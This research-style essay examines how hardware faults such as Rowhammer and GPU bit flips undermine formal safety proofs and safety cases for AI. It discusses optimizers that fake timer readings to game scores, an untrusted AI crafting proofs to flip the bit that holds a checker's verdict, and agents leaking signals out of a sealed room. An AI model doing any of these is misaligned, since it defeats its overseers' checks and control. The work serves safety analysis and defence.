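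These results are strong evidence that optimizing a score can produce programs that exploit flaws in how the score is computed, but weaker evidence that the share of exploits grows with optimization pressure. The published rates come from different models and tests, so the difference between 32.8% and 14.5% doesn't show what stronger optimization would do. Language models have also learned from text how timers and GPU streams work, so their exploits are closer to planning than to blind search.

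The software exploits are also far more common than helpful hardware errors could plausibly be. If each submission independently had a 14.5% chance of containing a winning exploit that the test missed, a search over just 30 submissions would have a 99% chance of including one. If hardware errors instead produced a false winner once in a trillion candidates, the chance of finding one in 30 submissions would be about 3 in 100 billion. For searches of this size, fixing the test software reduces the risk far more than modelling the GPU's circuits. The hardware would become the main concern only if designers had closed nearly all the software gaps, or if the agent knew enough about the chip to target its flaws.

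## What deliberate use of hardware flaws requires, and what has been observed

Security researchers have tried for more than a decade to exploit hardware flaws, so their work is good evidence of how hard this is. They have demonstrated many attacks in the laboratory, but nobody has confirmed a Rowhammer attack outside it. People disagree about whether that is because such attacks are impractical or because attackers have easier options.

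### The conditions for an attack

Around 2022, the LessWrong commenter anonymousaisafety, who mentions a career in hardware and software systems, argued that Rowhammer has too many requirements to be useful. The attacker has to know the target's exact hardware and software, and which bit in memory is worth flipping. The target has to run the attacker's code undisturbed for minutes to days without crashing, although flipping bits almost at random usually crashes a program.

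Some defences make these conditions harder to meet. A machine can regularly read through its memory and repair errors, a process called scrubbing. Three computers can also vote on every result, as in von Neumann's majority gate. If an attempt has a 1% chance of succeeding on each machine, independently of the others, about 100 attempts will affect just one machine and show up as a disagreement for every attempt that affects at least two.

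The commenter was answering a suggestion that securing computers against flaws like Rowhammer might take a superhuman AI. In the commenter's view, ordinary engineers can already do it by using fixed code in read-only memory, accepting very few inputs and adding redundant hardware. Security depends on what an attacker can control, so a more intelligent attacker has no advantage if there is nothing to control.

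More recent work supports the first condition. Fei (2026) reports in *ROBBIN* that each memory chip has its own set of bits that will flip, so an attack planned without knowing which ones they are works unreliably. An attack that accounted for each chip's measured weaknesses succeeded close to 90% of the time on three ordinary chips. It was designed to make small image classifiers give wrong answers to inputs containing a hidden trigger.

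Only controlled attacks require these conditions. According to *HammerSim* (2026), normal workloads have accidentally triggered Rowhammer bit flips, so a blind search could do the same.

### Twelve years without a confirmed attack

The commenter counted dozens of laboratory demonstrations of Rowhammer in the eight years after researchers described it, but no attacks in the wild. There still seem to have been none. *Безопасность за чужой счёт. AMD замедлила DDR5 ради защиты от гипотетической атаки* (Antipov, 29 October 2026) reported no confirmed Rowhammer attack in a real incident.

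Another LessWrong participant, persuaded by these arguments, added that the published record exaggerates the danger because researchers and journalists benefit from exploits that work and rarely publish ones that fail. The participant admitted relying on anonymousaisafety's expertise, which nobody in the discussion had verified.

The lack of confirmed attacks is weaker evidence than it looks, because an attack can be hard to recognise. A bit flipped by an attacker looks the same as one flipped by a stray particle, and a crash caused by an attack can look like any other crash. The commenter accepted that unknown attacks might exist but doubted that speculating about them was useful.

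It is also unclear how many machines are vulnerable. Heckel, Fiedler and colleagues (2026), in *FLIPPYRAM*, asked volunteers to test their own computers and found bit flips in 12.5% of the resulting data sets. According to a description of the team's talk at a Chaos Computer Club congress, this was 126 of 1,006 data sets from 822 systems, and it is a lower bound because about half the systems did not meet the testing tools' requirements. If all the flips came from the other half, the rate there was about one in four. The volunteers were not a random sample, so neither figure is a reliable estimate for computers in general.

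### Machines that run other people's code

The strongest reply to the commenter is that AI runs on machines that meet most of the conditions. Cloud companies rent out general-purpose servers for customers to run their own programs on. The comparison below is between these servers and a simple controller of the sort the commenter recommends.

| Condition | Sealed controller with fixed code | Rented GPU server |
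|---|---|---|
| The attacker can run code | No | Yes, as a customer |
| The attacker has enough time | No | Often, for as long as the rental lasts |
| The attacker knows the chip | Only from outside sources | Can test the chip during the rental |
| Separate machines vote on results | Sometimes | Rarely, because it multiplies the cost |
| A crash ends the attack | Usually | Often only delays it |

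The commenter accepted much of this and wrote that any platform that runs outsiders' code will eventually be broken into. The disagreement is therefore mostly about which machines matter. The list of conditions is more reassuring for a satellite's controller than for a data centre.

An agent attacking the machine it runs on would already have code there, but it would still need enough control over memory access. An agent that can write and run its own programs may have that control, while a language model that only returns text has very little.

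Another participant asked whether a system that watches for rogue AI could ever be secure, since it has to process complicated inputs and accept software updates. The commenter proposed having one group of computers inspect the traffic and send only short, fixed-format messages to a separate supervising machine, with a person reviewing each alarm. The commenter also pointed out that such a system could fail without anyone hacking it, because it didn't recognise a rogue AI. If it missed one in 20, better protection against Rowhammer would do little to make it more reliable.

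Another reply in these discussions was that some attacks can't be seen from any single level of description. The writer gave the example of an exploit they had only heard of, in which software varies the speed of a hard drive so that a nearby microphone can pick up data from a computer with no network connection. The speed changes seem pointless to someone who looks only at the software, and the microphone by itself is not an attack on the hardware, so a defender who reasoned about only one level would have no reason to connect them. This is a good argument for being able to move between levels, though it takes very little physics to notice that a drive makes audible noise.

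### Defences that researchers got around

The commenter regarded most new hardware attacks as old ones adapted to the latest defences, which implies that the defences keep failing. Google's *Supporting Rowhammer research to protect the DRAM ecosystem* reports that the TRRespass attack got around the common defence of refreshing the neighbours of heavily used rows, and that the later Half-Double and Blacksmith attacks were more efficient. A stronger defence counts the accesses to every row, but according to the post, current systems with DDR5, the newest common type of main memory, don't support it.

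In September 2025, a team from ETH Zurich and Google announced Phoenix, a Rowhammer attack on SK Hynix DDR5 memory. Antipov reports that the team flipped bits on all 15 modules it tested and gained extra privileges on an ordinary PC in 109 seconds. The Hacker News' *RowHammer Attack* (2025) quotes the Zurich group as saying that error correction inside the memory chips doesn't stop Rowhammer.

The chipmaker AMD responded with updates that let its Ryzen processors refresh memory differently. Antipov writes that the new mode is now the default on motherboards with recent versions of the update, and that it can slow a computer down or make manually tuned memory unstable. A physical effect with no confirmed victims has therefore already changed how ordinary computers run. Their owners can treat the new behavior as part of the abstract machine only because AMD's engineers took the physical memory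 into account.

### Bit flips in GPU memory

Until 2025, Rowhammer research dealt mainly with memory used by CPUs. In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) demonstrated the first such attack on a separate graphics card, Nvidia's RTX A6000. They tested four sections of its memory and produced only eight bit flips, but a single flip was enough to ruin an image classifier's accuracy.

The classifiers stored their weights as 16-bit numbers. Flipping the top exponent bit from 0 to 1 multiplies a small weight by 65,536, so 0.01 becomes about 655. Two of the four flips the team tried hit this bit. Either one could cut the accuracy of ResNet50, a standard image classifier, from 80% to less than 0.1%, which is about as accurate as guessing randomly among 1,000 categories. The other two flips hit fraction bits, which changed a weight by at most about 6%, and accuracy hardly changed.

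These are worst cases, because the team made 50 attempts for each flip, each damaging a different weight, and reported the most harmful. But with one of the two damaging flips, the most harmful of just the first eight attempts destroyed more than 99% of the accuracy, averaged over five classifiers.

For the experiment, the team assumed that the attacker and the victim shared a GPU with error correction turned off. They found no bit flips on two other Nvidia GPUs, the A100 and the RTX 3080. They didn't test language models, so the results don't show how much a single flip would harm one.

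The Hacker News reported in July 2025 that Nvidia was urging customers to turn on error correction. On the A6000, this slowed AI programs by 3% to 10% and used about 6.5% of the memory. It would have corrected all eight bit flips, since no two were in the same row.

Three more attacks followed in April 2026, each from a different research team. According to *Новые Rowhammer-атаки работают против машин с видеокартами Nvidia* (2026), an article in the Russian computing magazine Хакер, all three used bit flips in GPU memory to take control of the whole computer. Two of them worked only if the computer's hardware did not restrict which parts of main memory the GPU could reach. The third, GPUBreach, got past that restriction by combining the bit flips with bugs in Nvidia's driver. Its team had warned Nvidia and the large cloud companies in November 2025, and Google paid a reward of $600. The small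 sum may mean that Google did not consider the problem urgent.

### How error correction failed

In April 2026 researchers told Nvidia about a stronger attack that overcame the company's recommended defence. The attack, described in *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026), produced about 114,000 bit flips per gigabyte on the same model of GPU, compared with 16 in the 2025 experiment, and about 378,000 on an RTX A5000.

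The error correction on these GPUs probably works on groups of 16 bytes. Two flips in a group are more than it can repair, and three can lead it to "repair" the data wrongly without an alarm. If n flips land at random among W groups, the expected number of groups with two flips is about

$$\frac{n^2}{2W}$$

In the part of the A5000's memory that the team tested, n was about 94,000 and W about 16.8 million, so chance alone would produce about 265 pairs. The team found 306, so there were enough flips to defeat the error correction without much clustering. The expected number of pairs grows with the square of the number of flips, which also explains why the defence had seemed safe a year earlier. On the A6000, the new attack produced about 7,000 times as many flips as the first one, and therefore about 50 million times as many expected pairs.

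A very simple fault model, with no physics beyond the rate of bit flips, would have predicted this failure if the rate had been right. But Nvidia's customers couldn't have learned that rate by reasoning about their programs, and it rose by a factor of thousands when researchers experimented further with the hardware. An agent whose fault model used the 2025 rate would have reasonably but wrongly trusted its memory.

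With error correction on, the A6000 had about one uncorrectable error an hour under attack. Each error stopped every program on the GPU until someone reset it. The commenter lists crashes as an obstacle to the attacker, but here they also do damage. If each recovery took 18 minutes, the GPU would be unusable about 23% of the time.

The team also took control of the host computer while its error correction was on. Preparation took about four days, and the attack took less than two minutes. This fits the commenter's requirement of a long, undisturbed period on a known machine. The attacker had the machine to itself, as someone who rents a whole server would.

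Lin and colleagues found no bit flips on the newer workstation GPUs they tested, or on any they tested with high-bandwidth memory, which data-centre GPUs such as the A100 and H100 use. They can't say whether those GPUs are immune or whether a different attack would work. So far, the evidence of flips comes from workstation cards that some cloud companies also rent out, not from the data-centre GPUs developers use to train the largest models.

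Nvidia changed its advice in August 2026. OSG (2026), a notice to research centres that share computing power, reports Nvidia's view that neither error correction alone nor a driver update fully solves the problem. Nvidia recommends combining error correction with limits on the GPU's access to main memory, and watching for unusual numbers of memory errors. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* reports that the GPUThor team's code is due for release on 15 November 2026, which would reduce the expertise needed for an attack.

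### AI systems and hardware flaws

University researchers discovered the GPU attacks described above. As of late 2026, there seems to be no public report of an AI system discovering a physical flaw like Rowhammer by itself. Published accounts of the 2026 incidents in which AI agents entered outside systems describe software and configuration faults, such as badly isolated test environments, rather than physical effects.

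Some of the work is already automatic, however. Fei's method measures which bits flip on a chip, then searches for the arrangement of a model's weights in memory that makes those flips most useful. This is an ordinary search algorithm, not an AI agent, but it optimizes against the physical weaknesses of one particular chip. Much of the remaining work is writing programs, running them many times and measuring what happens. A capable coding agent could plausibly do that, given the right machine and enough time. There are no reports of an agent trying, but that doesn't show that none has.

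### The cheapest gap

Attackers usually take the easiest way in, and someone who can succeed with a five-year-old flaw has little reason to spend four days studying a memory chip. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) reports the GPU attacks of April 2026 and remarks that there are easier ways to run unwanted code on a home computer. The same column describes malware in more than 50 apps in Google's official store. The malware used 22 exploits, all for flaws fixed in Android updates from May 2021 or earlier.

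Attackers choose the easiest route, which explains the lack of Rowhammer attacks without assuming that Rowhammer is impractical. Suppose an attacker can enter a server through any of 20 software flaws, each of which takes a day to exploit, or through a hardware flaw that takes ten days. The attacker will choose software. If the server's owner fixes 19 of the software flaws, the attacker will use the last one, and the count of hardware attacks will still be zero. The hardware flaw becomes the best option only after the owner fixes that one too. A long record without hardware attacks therefore shows that they take more effort than the alternatives, but not how much more, and attackers could switch to hardware suddenly.

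The argument also applies to an optimizer that exploits flaws in its own scoring, as the GPU kernels did when they made a timer give false readings. A blind search first exploits the flaw that the most candidates hit by chance, while an agent that plans first exploits the one that takes the least effort to find and use. For now, both exploit software flaws first, and physical effects would matter more as designers fix those flaws.

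That could happen faster if AI tools become good at finding and repairing software bugs. But the same tools might find new software flaws faster than anyone repairs them, in which case attackers would have no reason to turn to hardware. Rowhammer could also become harder to exploit while plenty of software flaws remain, if memory makers adopt the defence that counts every access to every row. Attackers can also combine hardware and software flaws. GPUBreach needed both a bit flip and a driver bug, so fixing either would have stopped it.

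## Safety arguments that assume the hardware runs the program

Formal verification aims to remove whole classes of software flaws at once by proving mathematically that a program meets its specification for every possible input. Some researchers hope to use it to make advanced AI safe. But every proof about a program covers the system only down to some level above the physical machine, and anyone who relies on the proof assumes that the hardware below that level behaves as its designers describe.

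### From specification to physics

The scoring program shows where safety arguments make this assumption. The agent's designers write down their idea of which worlds are good as the specification S. Programmers write source code to compute S, and a compiler turns the source code into machine code, a list of very simple instructions. The processor's instruction set defines what each instruction should do. Circuit designers arrange gates to carry out the instructions, and a factory makes chips that should behave like the circuit.

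A typical proof about a program covers only the link between the specification and the source code. Such a proof would succeed for the scoring program, because the code has no bugs. The machine would still return 999,999,999 for the peculiar world w\*, because the failure is at the last link, where accessing one row of memory disturbs another.

Proofs can cover some of the other links. Xavier Leroy and his colleagues proved that CompCert, their C compiler, produces machine code that behaves like the source code. Chip designers use proofs to check that circuits behave as intended, though mostly for small parts of a chip. In work published in 2023, a proof that one circuit divides numbers correctly took seven and a half hours of computing. To check larger designs, designers still need to run random tests on a simulated chip.

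Buyers can easily overestimate such proofs. In the 1980s, companies marketed a British microprocessor called Viper as verified. Avra Cohn of the University of Cambridge had proved that a model of its circuit matched, in some important respects, a more abstract description of what the chip should do. Both were mathematical objects, so her proofs did not cover the physical chips that customers bought.

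Someone has to measure a chip to establish that it matches its circuit description, because proof alone can't connect a description to a physical object.

### What the seL4 developers leave to the hardware

The best-known verified program is seL4, a small operating-system kernel. A kernel controls a computer's memory and keeps its programs apart. In 2009 the developers completed a machine-checked proof that seL4's C code implements an abstract specification. Their report, *seL4*, states that the proof assumes the compiler, assembly code, hardware and boot code are correct.

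Later work extended the seL4 proof to cover security properties and machine code. A list of seL4's known caveats describes proofs that the specification implies integrity (no program writes data without authority), confidentiality (no program reads data without authority) and isolation between programs. For some processors, an automatic tool also checks the machine code against the C code, so users no longer have to trust the compiler. seL4's overview of the proofs states that they rule out common errors such as buffer overflows, but that not every proof is available on every platform.

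| Link | What supports it in seL4 |
|---|---|
| What people want → specification | Proofs of integrity, confidentiality and isolation on some platforms, and human judgement for the rest |
| Specification → C code | Machine-checked proof |
| C code → machine code | Automatic proof on some processors |
| Machine code → instruction set | Formal model, with assumptions about caches and hand-written assembly code |
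| Instruction set → circuit | Assumption |
| Circuit → physical chip | Assumption |

seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* gives the details. On ARM processors, the developers assume that about 340 lines of assembly code are correct. They leave out about 1,200 lines that start the kernel. They also assume that the hardware works as their formal model predicts, that nobody has tampered with it, and that it stays within its operating conditions.

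The proofs also leave out how the translation lookaside buffer (TLB) works. The TLB is a small memory in the processor that stores recent address translations. Modelling it would complicate every proof, because even a read from memory can change what the TLB holds. Researchers have since built a formal model of a TLB for one family of ARM processors. Like the abstract models of Spectre, it represents the relevant behaviour without describing transistors.

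The developers' confidentiality proof assumes that the hardware model includes every channel through which information can escape, an assumption they acknowledge is false. The proof covers data stored in the kernel but not leaks through timing. They also warn that its predictions do not apply if the hardware is faulty or a cosmic ray changes memory.

A short assumption such as "the hardware works correctly" can leave important conditions unstated. The integrity proof shows that a program can't change memory without permission to write to it. With Rowhammer, though, a program can flip bits in another program's memory just by reading its own. The proof is still valid, because it assumes that memory cells change only when something writes to them. But someone who relied on the proof and forgot this assumption would be wrong about many real computers.

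The seL4 proofs also assume that any device that can write to main memory without going through the processor, such as a GPU, is absent or does not misbehave. Hardware can restrict which parts of memory a device reaches, but the x64 configuration in a newer list of verified seL4 configurations excludes Intel's version of this protection. Two of the three GPU attacks of April 2026 depended on the GPU having unrestricted access to main memory. An operator who runs AI on GPUs would therefore need a separate argument covering the GPU's access to main memory.

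A proof with a list of assumptions is still much better than no proof, because reviewers can check a few specific points instead of reading many thousands of lines of code. The developers think the errors most likely to matter are in these assumptions rather than in the logic or the software that checked the proof.

### What a proof about a program establishes

The philosopher James Fetzer argued in *Program verification* (1988) that verification cannot, even in theory, be a completely reliable way to guarantee a program's performance, because no proof can guarantee how a physical machine will behave. He distinguished an algorithm, a logical structure, from a program, which he called a causal model of that structure. A mathematician can deduce facts about an algorithm from definitions, but a program in a computer's memory is part of a physical system, and people learn what physical systems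 do by observing them.

The article angered many computer scientists. *Editorial Process Verification*, a letter to the same journal in 1989, accused Fetzer of misrepresenting the field by claiming that it aimed at an absolute guarantee. Ladkin (2019), in *Fetzer*, gives a short counterexample to the claim that verification is impossible. If a specification is true whatever happens, one step of logic proves that any program meets it. This works only because such a specification rules nothing out. Proving that a program meets a specification that rules out a physically possible result, such as a score of 999,999,999, requires a premise about the machine.

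A better reply is that a proof establishes a conditional. Let A be the statement that the hardware and everything else in the list of assumptions behave as described, and let G be the statement that the running machine meets its specification. The proof shows that if A is true, then G is true. If the proof is correct, G can fail only when A fails, so

$$P(\neg G) \leq P(\neg A)$$

The proof means a user no longer has to worry about every line of code and every possible input, only about whether the hardware assumptions, A, hold. Many programs share these assumptions, so evidence that engineers collect about a chip for one program can also support the others.

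Lawrence Paulson, who created the Isabelle proof software that the seL4 developers used, points out in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer* (2025) that people who verify a secure system usually assume its encryption is unbreakable. Someone has to address each assumption like this, but not necessarily with a formal proof. For encryption, that might mean years of attempts to break it, and for a memory chip it means physical tests.

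Fetzer agreed with more of this than his critics suggested. In an online debate in 1990, he wrote that he had always accepted verification as a branch of applied mathematics. In a summary of the positions, he said that a proof alone might be enough for a video game, where mistakes matter little, but not for radiation therapy, where people must also test the system. Another participant, Charlie Martin, found almost nothing in the summary to disagree with.

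Fetzer was right that a proof, though it covers every input, applies only to an idealised machine. Testing the real machine doesn't fully close this gap, because tests cover only a few inputs. A proof and tests together will almost certainly miss an error that one rare input causes on one physical chip, such as the false score for w\*.

MIRI's *Mathematical Proofs Improve But Don't Guarantee Security, Safety, and Friendliness* applied similar caution to AI in 2013. It used the example of encryption methods that their inventors call "provably secure". The proofs usually leave out side channels, such as a computer's power use or radio emissions, which attackers have used to break real systems. Proofs can also be wrong. In 2007 a team published a digital signature scheme with a four-page security proof, and in 2009 other researchers broke the scheme and exposed an error in the proof.

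MIRI gave two reasons why no AI could be provably friendly in the strongest sense: the specification may not capture everything people care about, and the proof may contain a mistake. Hardware faults are a third reason, and they would remain even if the specification and proof were perfect. MIRI concluded that a system with a proof might work and that one without a proof definitely won't. The examples show only that proofs can fail, so they support the first claim but not the second.

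### Proofs supplied by an untrusted AI

*Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) gives proof a much larger role. In its plan, people write the safety specification, perhaps with AI assistance, and an AI writes a program together with a proof that the program meets it. Nobody has to trust the AI, because a simple checker examines the proof. One such checker is about 300 lines of Python. "Provably compliant hardware" would run only programs that have an acceptable proof. A DNA synthesis machine, for instance, would not operate without a proof of safety.

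The plan relies on the true claim that no AI, however intelligent, can do what is provably impossible. But a proof shows that something is impossible only within a model. In the abstract machine, reading one row of memory provably cannot change a neighbouring row, yet programs change neighbouring rows this way on real chips. A more intelligent AI could look for physical behaviour that the model leaves out, without having to defeat the logic of the proof.

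Tegmark and Omohundro also argue that if a safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate it, and a sufficiently powerful AI may find it. They infer this from Gödel's completeness theorem, which says that any statement that holds in every model of a set of axioms can be proved from those axioms. This is a good reason to want a proof, but the theorem covers only models that fit the axioms, so a proof gives no protection on a machine that doesn't fit them.

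*Provably safe systems* acknowledges this gap between program and hardware, and lists a formal framework for hardware among its open problems. The framework would treat a physical device as approximately a computation, bound the error in that approximation, and work out how the error could affect the device's behaviour. This calls for worst-case accuracy, which a search for high scores requires. The paper also calls for devices that sense temperature, radiation, electric fields and other signs of tampering, and erase their secret keys during an attack. Ideally, a proof would show that the sensors detect every physically possible attack.

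Elsewhere in the paper, Tegmark and Omohundro describe the hardware that checks proofs as cheap and extremely reliable. That is true for ordinary proofs, but here an untrusted AI writes the proof and so chooses the checker's input. It might write a very long proof that makes the checker look up the same few facts repeatedly, so that these reads disturb the memory holding the verdict. This would be hard, because the AI would need to know the chip and how the checker stores its data, and the cache would absorb many of the repeated reads.

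The defence is also fairly easy, because checking a proof takes much less time than finding one. An operator could rewrite the proof in a standard order, store it at random addresses and run different checkers on different kinds of machine. But an operator or designer who knew only the abstract machine would have no reason to take these precautions, because they wouldn't know that a pattern of memory access can change a bit.

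### Bringing physics into the model

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) tries to include the physical world from the start. It proposes that every safety-critical AI system should have three parts: a world model that describes how the AI's outputs affect the world, a safety specification that defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces either a proof that the AI meets the specification or a limit on the probability of harm.

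Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety they would provide. Near the top are models formally verified as sound abstractions of the laws of physics. A sound abstraction allows everything the detailed system can do, but may also allow things the system can't do. One reason they give for this rigour is that attackers have already compromised formally verified systems through the physical properties of their chips.

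A sound abstraction of memory could allow every bit in the rows at risk to take either value once a program has used a row more than a certain number of times. A proof on this model holds whichever of those bits flip, so the model does not have to predict them. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest the same approach for people, whose behaviour is too complicated to predict exactly. However, few properties can be proved if the model is very permissive. The model must also cover every row at risk, including the distant ones that ColumnDisturb affects.

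If the world model isn't certain to be right, its users can include that doubt in the guarantee. Suppose the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step, and a proof shows that the AI stays safe for n steps if the model is right. Dalrymple and colleagues then put the probability of safety at no less than

$$(1-\varepsilon)^n$$

If ε is one in a million, the formula gives 99% for 10,000 steps but only 37% for a million. It requires ε to hold for the actions the AI takes. If engineers measured ε during ordinary operation, but the AI picks actions because they look good in the model, it may keep choosing steps where the model is wrong.

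The AI researcher Ben Goertzel, quoted in *On Controllability of AI* (2020), warns that a safety proof based on current physics could lose its relevance when physicists revise their theories. Dalrymple and colleagues answer that current theories are accurate in the conditions where AI systems operate, and that the specification can require the system to stay within those conditions. Their answer is convincing for computer hardware, since Rowhammer and ColumnDisturb surprised engineers without requiring any new law of physics. The danger is that the model of a particular chip omits a known kind of effect.

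In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Dickson (2024) argues that neither proposal will produce strong guarantees soon. He compares them with the landing of NASA's Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. Engineers had used formal verification to show that bugs in the lander's software would not make it fail. They had no proof that the landing would succeed, or even that a defective transistor wouldn't stop the program. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis that Dickson cites attributes about 20% of the risk to software. On those figures, perfect software would have reduced the failure rate only from about 50% to 40%.

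Most of the remaining 40% has nothing to do with computers, so the example is more relevant to world models than to chips. Dickson's other hardware argument is more direct. Suppose a DNA synthesis machine comes with a proof that it can't make dangerous sequences. A buyer can check the logic but can't easily tell whether the machine on the bench matches the one in the proof, with the same wiring and no manufacturing defects or hidden additions. Someone who uses an AI over the internet can't inspect the machine at all. Dickson concludes that such guarantees would require intensive and continuous physical inspection. The defective processors at Alibaba Cloud support his conclusion, since they had the same circuit diagrams as healthy chips of the same designs.

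A reader of Dickson's post objected that he had attacked a more ambitious proposal than the one actually made. Dickson imagines simulating a whole human body to prove that a DNA sequence is harmless. Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest narrower goals, such as a machine that provably can't make certain listed pathogens, or a computer that nobody can log in to without the right credentials. These goals need much less biology, but they still depend on the hardware. Hatfield-Dodds (2024), in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, likes formal verification as one method among several but thinks many papers claim too much for it.

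Omohundro replied to Dickson, agreeing that testing can limit the probability of error when the tests resemble ordinary use. But he wrote that a system's statistical correctness doesn't matter to an adversary, who looks for the strange cases that tests leave out. He gave Rowhammer as an example. Manufacturers' remedies so far have been makeshift, and attackers have found ways around them. In his view, a full solution will probably need a formal model of the electromagnetic and material physics of the memory chip. Engineers could use the model to identify every dangerous pattern of access, then translate programs into equivalent versions that provably avoid those patterns.

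This is the strongest case in the debate for modelling physics below the level of a fault model. A list of faults written before 2025 would have omitted ColumnDisturb, while a good model of the shared wires might have revealed it. But engineers would use the physical model once to produce a set of rules, and the agent, or the compiler that prepares its programs, would need only those rules. The engineers would also need measurements, because some rows are much weaker than others. Counting the accesses to every row and refreshing its neighbours would require less theory, though the refreshes would have to cover every row that shares a wire.

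Other participants disagreed about whether anyone can build such models from basic physics. Omohundro argued that physicists already have complete laws for everyday conditions, and that each branch of engineering has models based on them. A critic replied that engineers use different approximations for each problem, rely on measurements to find them, and build in large margins to suppress effects they can't model. Noise margins are a good example, but engineers did not design them to withstand a program that searches for the largest disturbance.

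### A theorem that assumes a sealed room

A theorem's stated assumptions can also cover part of the physical world. In *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (2020), Michael Cohen, Badri Vellambi and Marcus Hutter describe an agent that works in a sealed room with a human operator. The agent tries to maximise its reward only within the current episode, which ends when the door opens. Its effects on the outside world therefore can't increase its reward in time, so it has no reason to seek power there.

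The agent still has to learn that its reward does not depend on events outside the room. It might adopt a model that fits all its experience so far but wrongly makes the reward depend on them. To discourage this, the designers give less initial weight to models that need more memory. They assume that such a false model needs more memory than an equally accurate harmless one, because it also has to represent the outside world. Given this and some other assumptions, they prove that the probability of the agent eventually using only harmless models approaches 1 as the penalty on memory increases.

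A program can vary a computer's radio emissions by changing how it uses memory, so information might escape through a wall that stops people and cables. The theorem shows that the agent would gain from sending such signals only if something outside could respond and raise its reward before the door opened. The builders therefore have to block signals in both directions, or at least make sure that no response can arrive in time.

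The assumptions about the room don't cover the computer inside it. The proof concerns an agent that always follows its mathematical definition. If a fault changed the program so that it valued rewards in later episodes, the agent would have a reason to influence the outside world, and the theorem would no longer apply. But if the agent learned to flip the bits that store its current reward, it would become useless and still have no reason to influence the outside world.

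### How the chances of failure add up

The union bound combines these sources of doubt. The chance that at least one of several things goes wrong is at most the sum of their separate chances, even if the failures are related. Suppose an AI system comes with a safety proof, and its developers estimate these probabilities, which are only illustrative:

- The specification fails to rule out some serious harm: 10⁻²
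- The proof checker accepts an invalid proof: 10⁻⁶
- The compiler produces wrong machine code: 10⁻⁵
- A random hardware fault changes a result that matters: 10⁻⁹

If these are the only ways the argument can fail, then

$$P(\text{failure}) \leq 10^{-2}+10^{-6}+10^{-5}+10^{-9} = 0.010011001$$

The limit is about 1%, and the hardware contributes only a ten-millionth of it. Perfect hardware would lower the limit by one in a billion, while fixing a tenth of the risk in the specification would lower it by one in a thousand, which is a million times as much. Figures like these are a strong argument for developers to spend almost all their effort on the specification and treat the hardware as a minor concern.

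The last figure describes inputs that nobody chose for their effect on the hardware, so it no longer applies once the system selects its own inputs. A search can find the rare inputs that cause faults. Suppose each candidate plan has a one in a billion chance of triggering a fault that makes the system choose it, and the system acts on its choice without checking the plan again. The other three figures stay the same in this table.

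| How the system gets its input | Hardware's contribution | Limit on the total |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary use | 10⁻⁹ | 1.0% |
| Best of 10 million candidates | up to 1% | 2.0% |
| Best of 100 million candidates | up to 10% | 11% |
| Deliberate choice of an input known to cause the fault | up to 100% | none |

With 10 million candidates, the hardware is as large a risk as the specification. Checking the winning candidate on a different kind of machine can bring the hardware's share of the risk back down.

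Selection can raise the other figures too. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that, because of Goodhart's law, a specification may need to be extremely accurate if a powerful optimizer works against it. An AI searching through possible proofs might also find a bug in the checker. So the hardware may remain the smallest risk even in a strong search, but the AI's developers can't show this with a figure measured during ordinary use.

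### How to state the assumption

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Engineers have long written safety cases for other dangerous technologies, but the practice is still unsettled for the most capable AI systems. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) aims to rethink the foundations of that practice.

"The hardware works correctly" is a poor assumption for a safety case because it is false for some machines and an inspector can't measure it. A better assumption for a proof-checking machine might be: "On these servers, with memory error correction on and no GPUs attached, hardware faults cause at most one wrong approval in a billion. This limit covers proofs from an untrusted AI, as long as our software first rewrites them in a standard order. The AI can't run its own programs on these servers."

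This version names particular machines because fault rates can vary a hundredfold between processor designs. It also states who chooses the inputs, which can matter more than the fault rate, as the union bound shows. The developers would have to add which faults could affect several servers at once, or a reader might multiply the servers' failure rates as if they were independent. They would also have to describe their tests. A vendor's diagnostics would not be enough, since they missed most of the faulty machines Lei and colleagues examined.

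The assumption also needs an expiry date. A 2025 safety case that relied on error correction to protect a GPU from Rowhammer would have become unsound in 2026, when researchers overcame that defence, even if the program, the proof and the chip had stayed the same.

Dalrymple and colleagues recommend monitoring a running system for signs that its world model is wrong and having a backup ready to take over. They also suggest approving a system only for a limited period, after which it must pass verification again or shut down safely. Monitoring can reveal some failures before that period ends. For hardware, operators could watch for unusual numbers of memory errors. Silent data corruption doesn't appear in those counts, so they would also have to repeat a sample of calculations on other machines and compare the results.

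A safety argument for an AI that can write and run its own programs needs a stricter assumption, because an average fault rate may not apply to any of the programs the AI chooses. Its developers could show that those programs can't create the conditions for a known fault, for instance, because the memory counts every access and refreshes all the rows at risk. If they can't show this, they should assume the fault will happen and argue that the system stays safe anyway.
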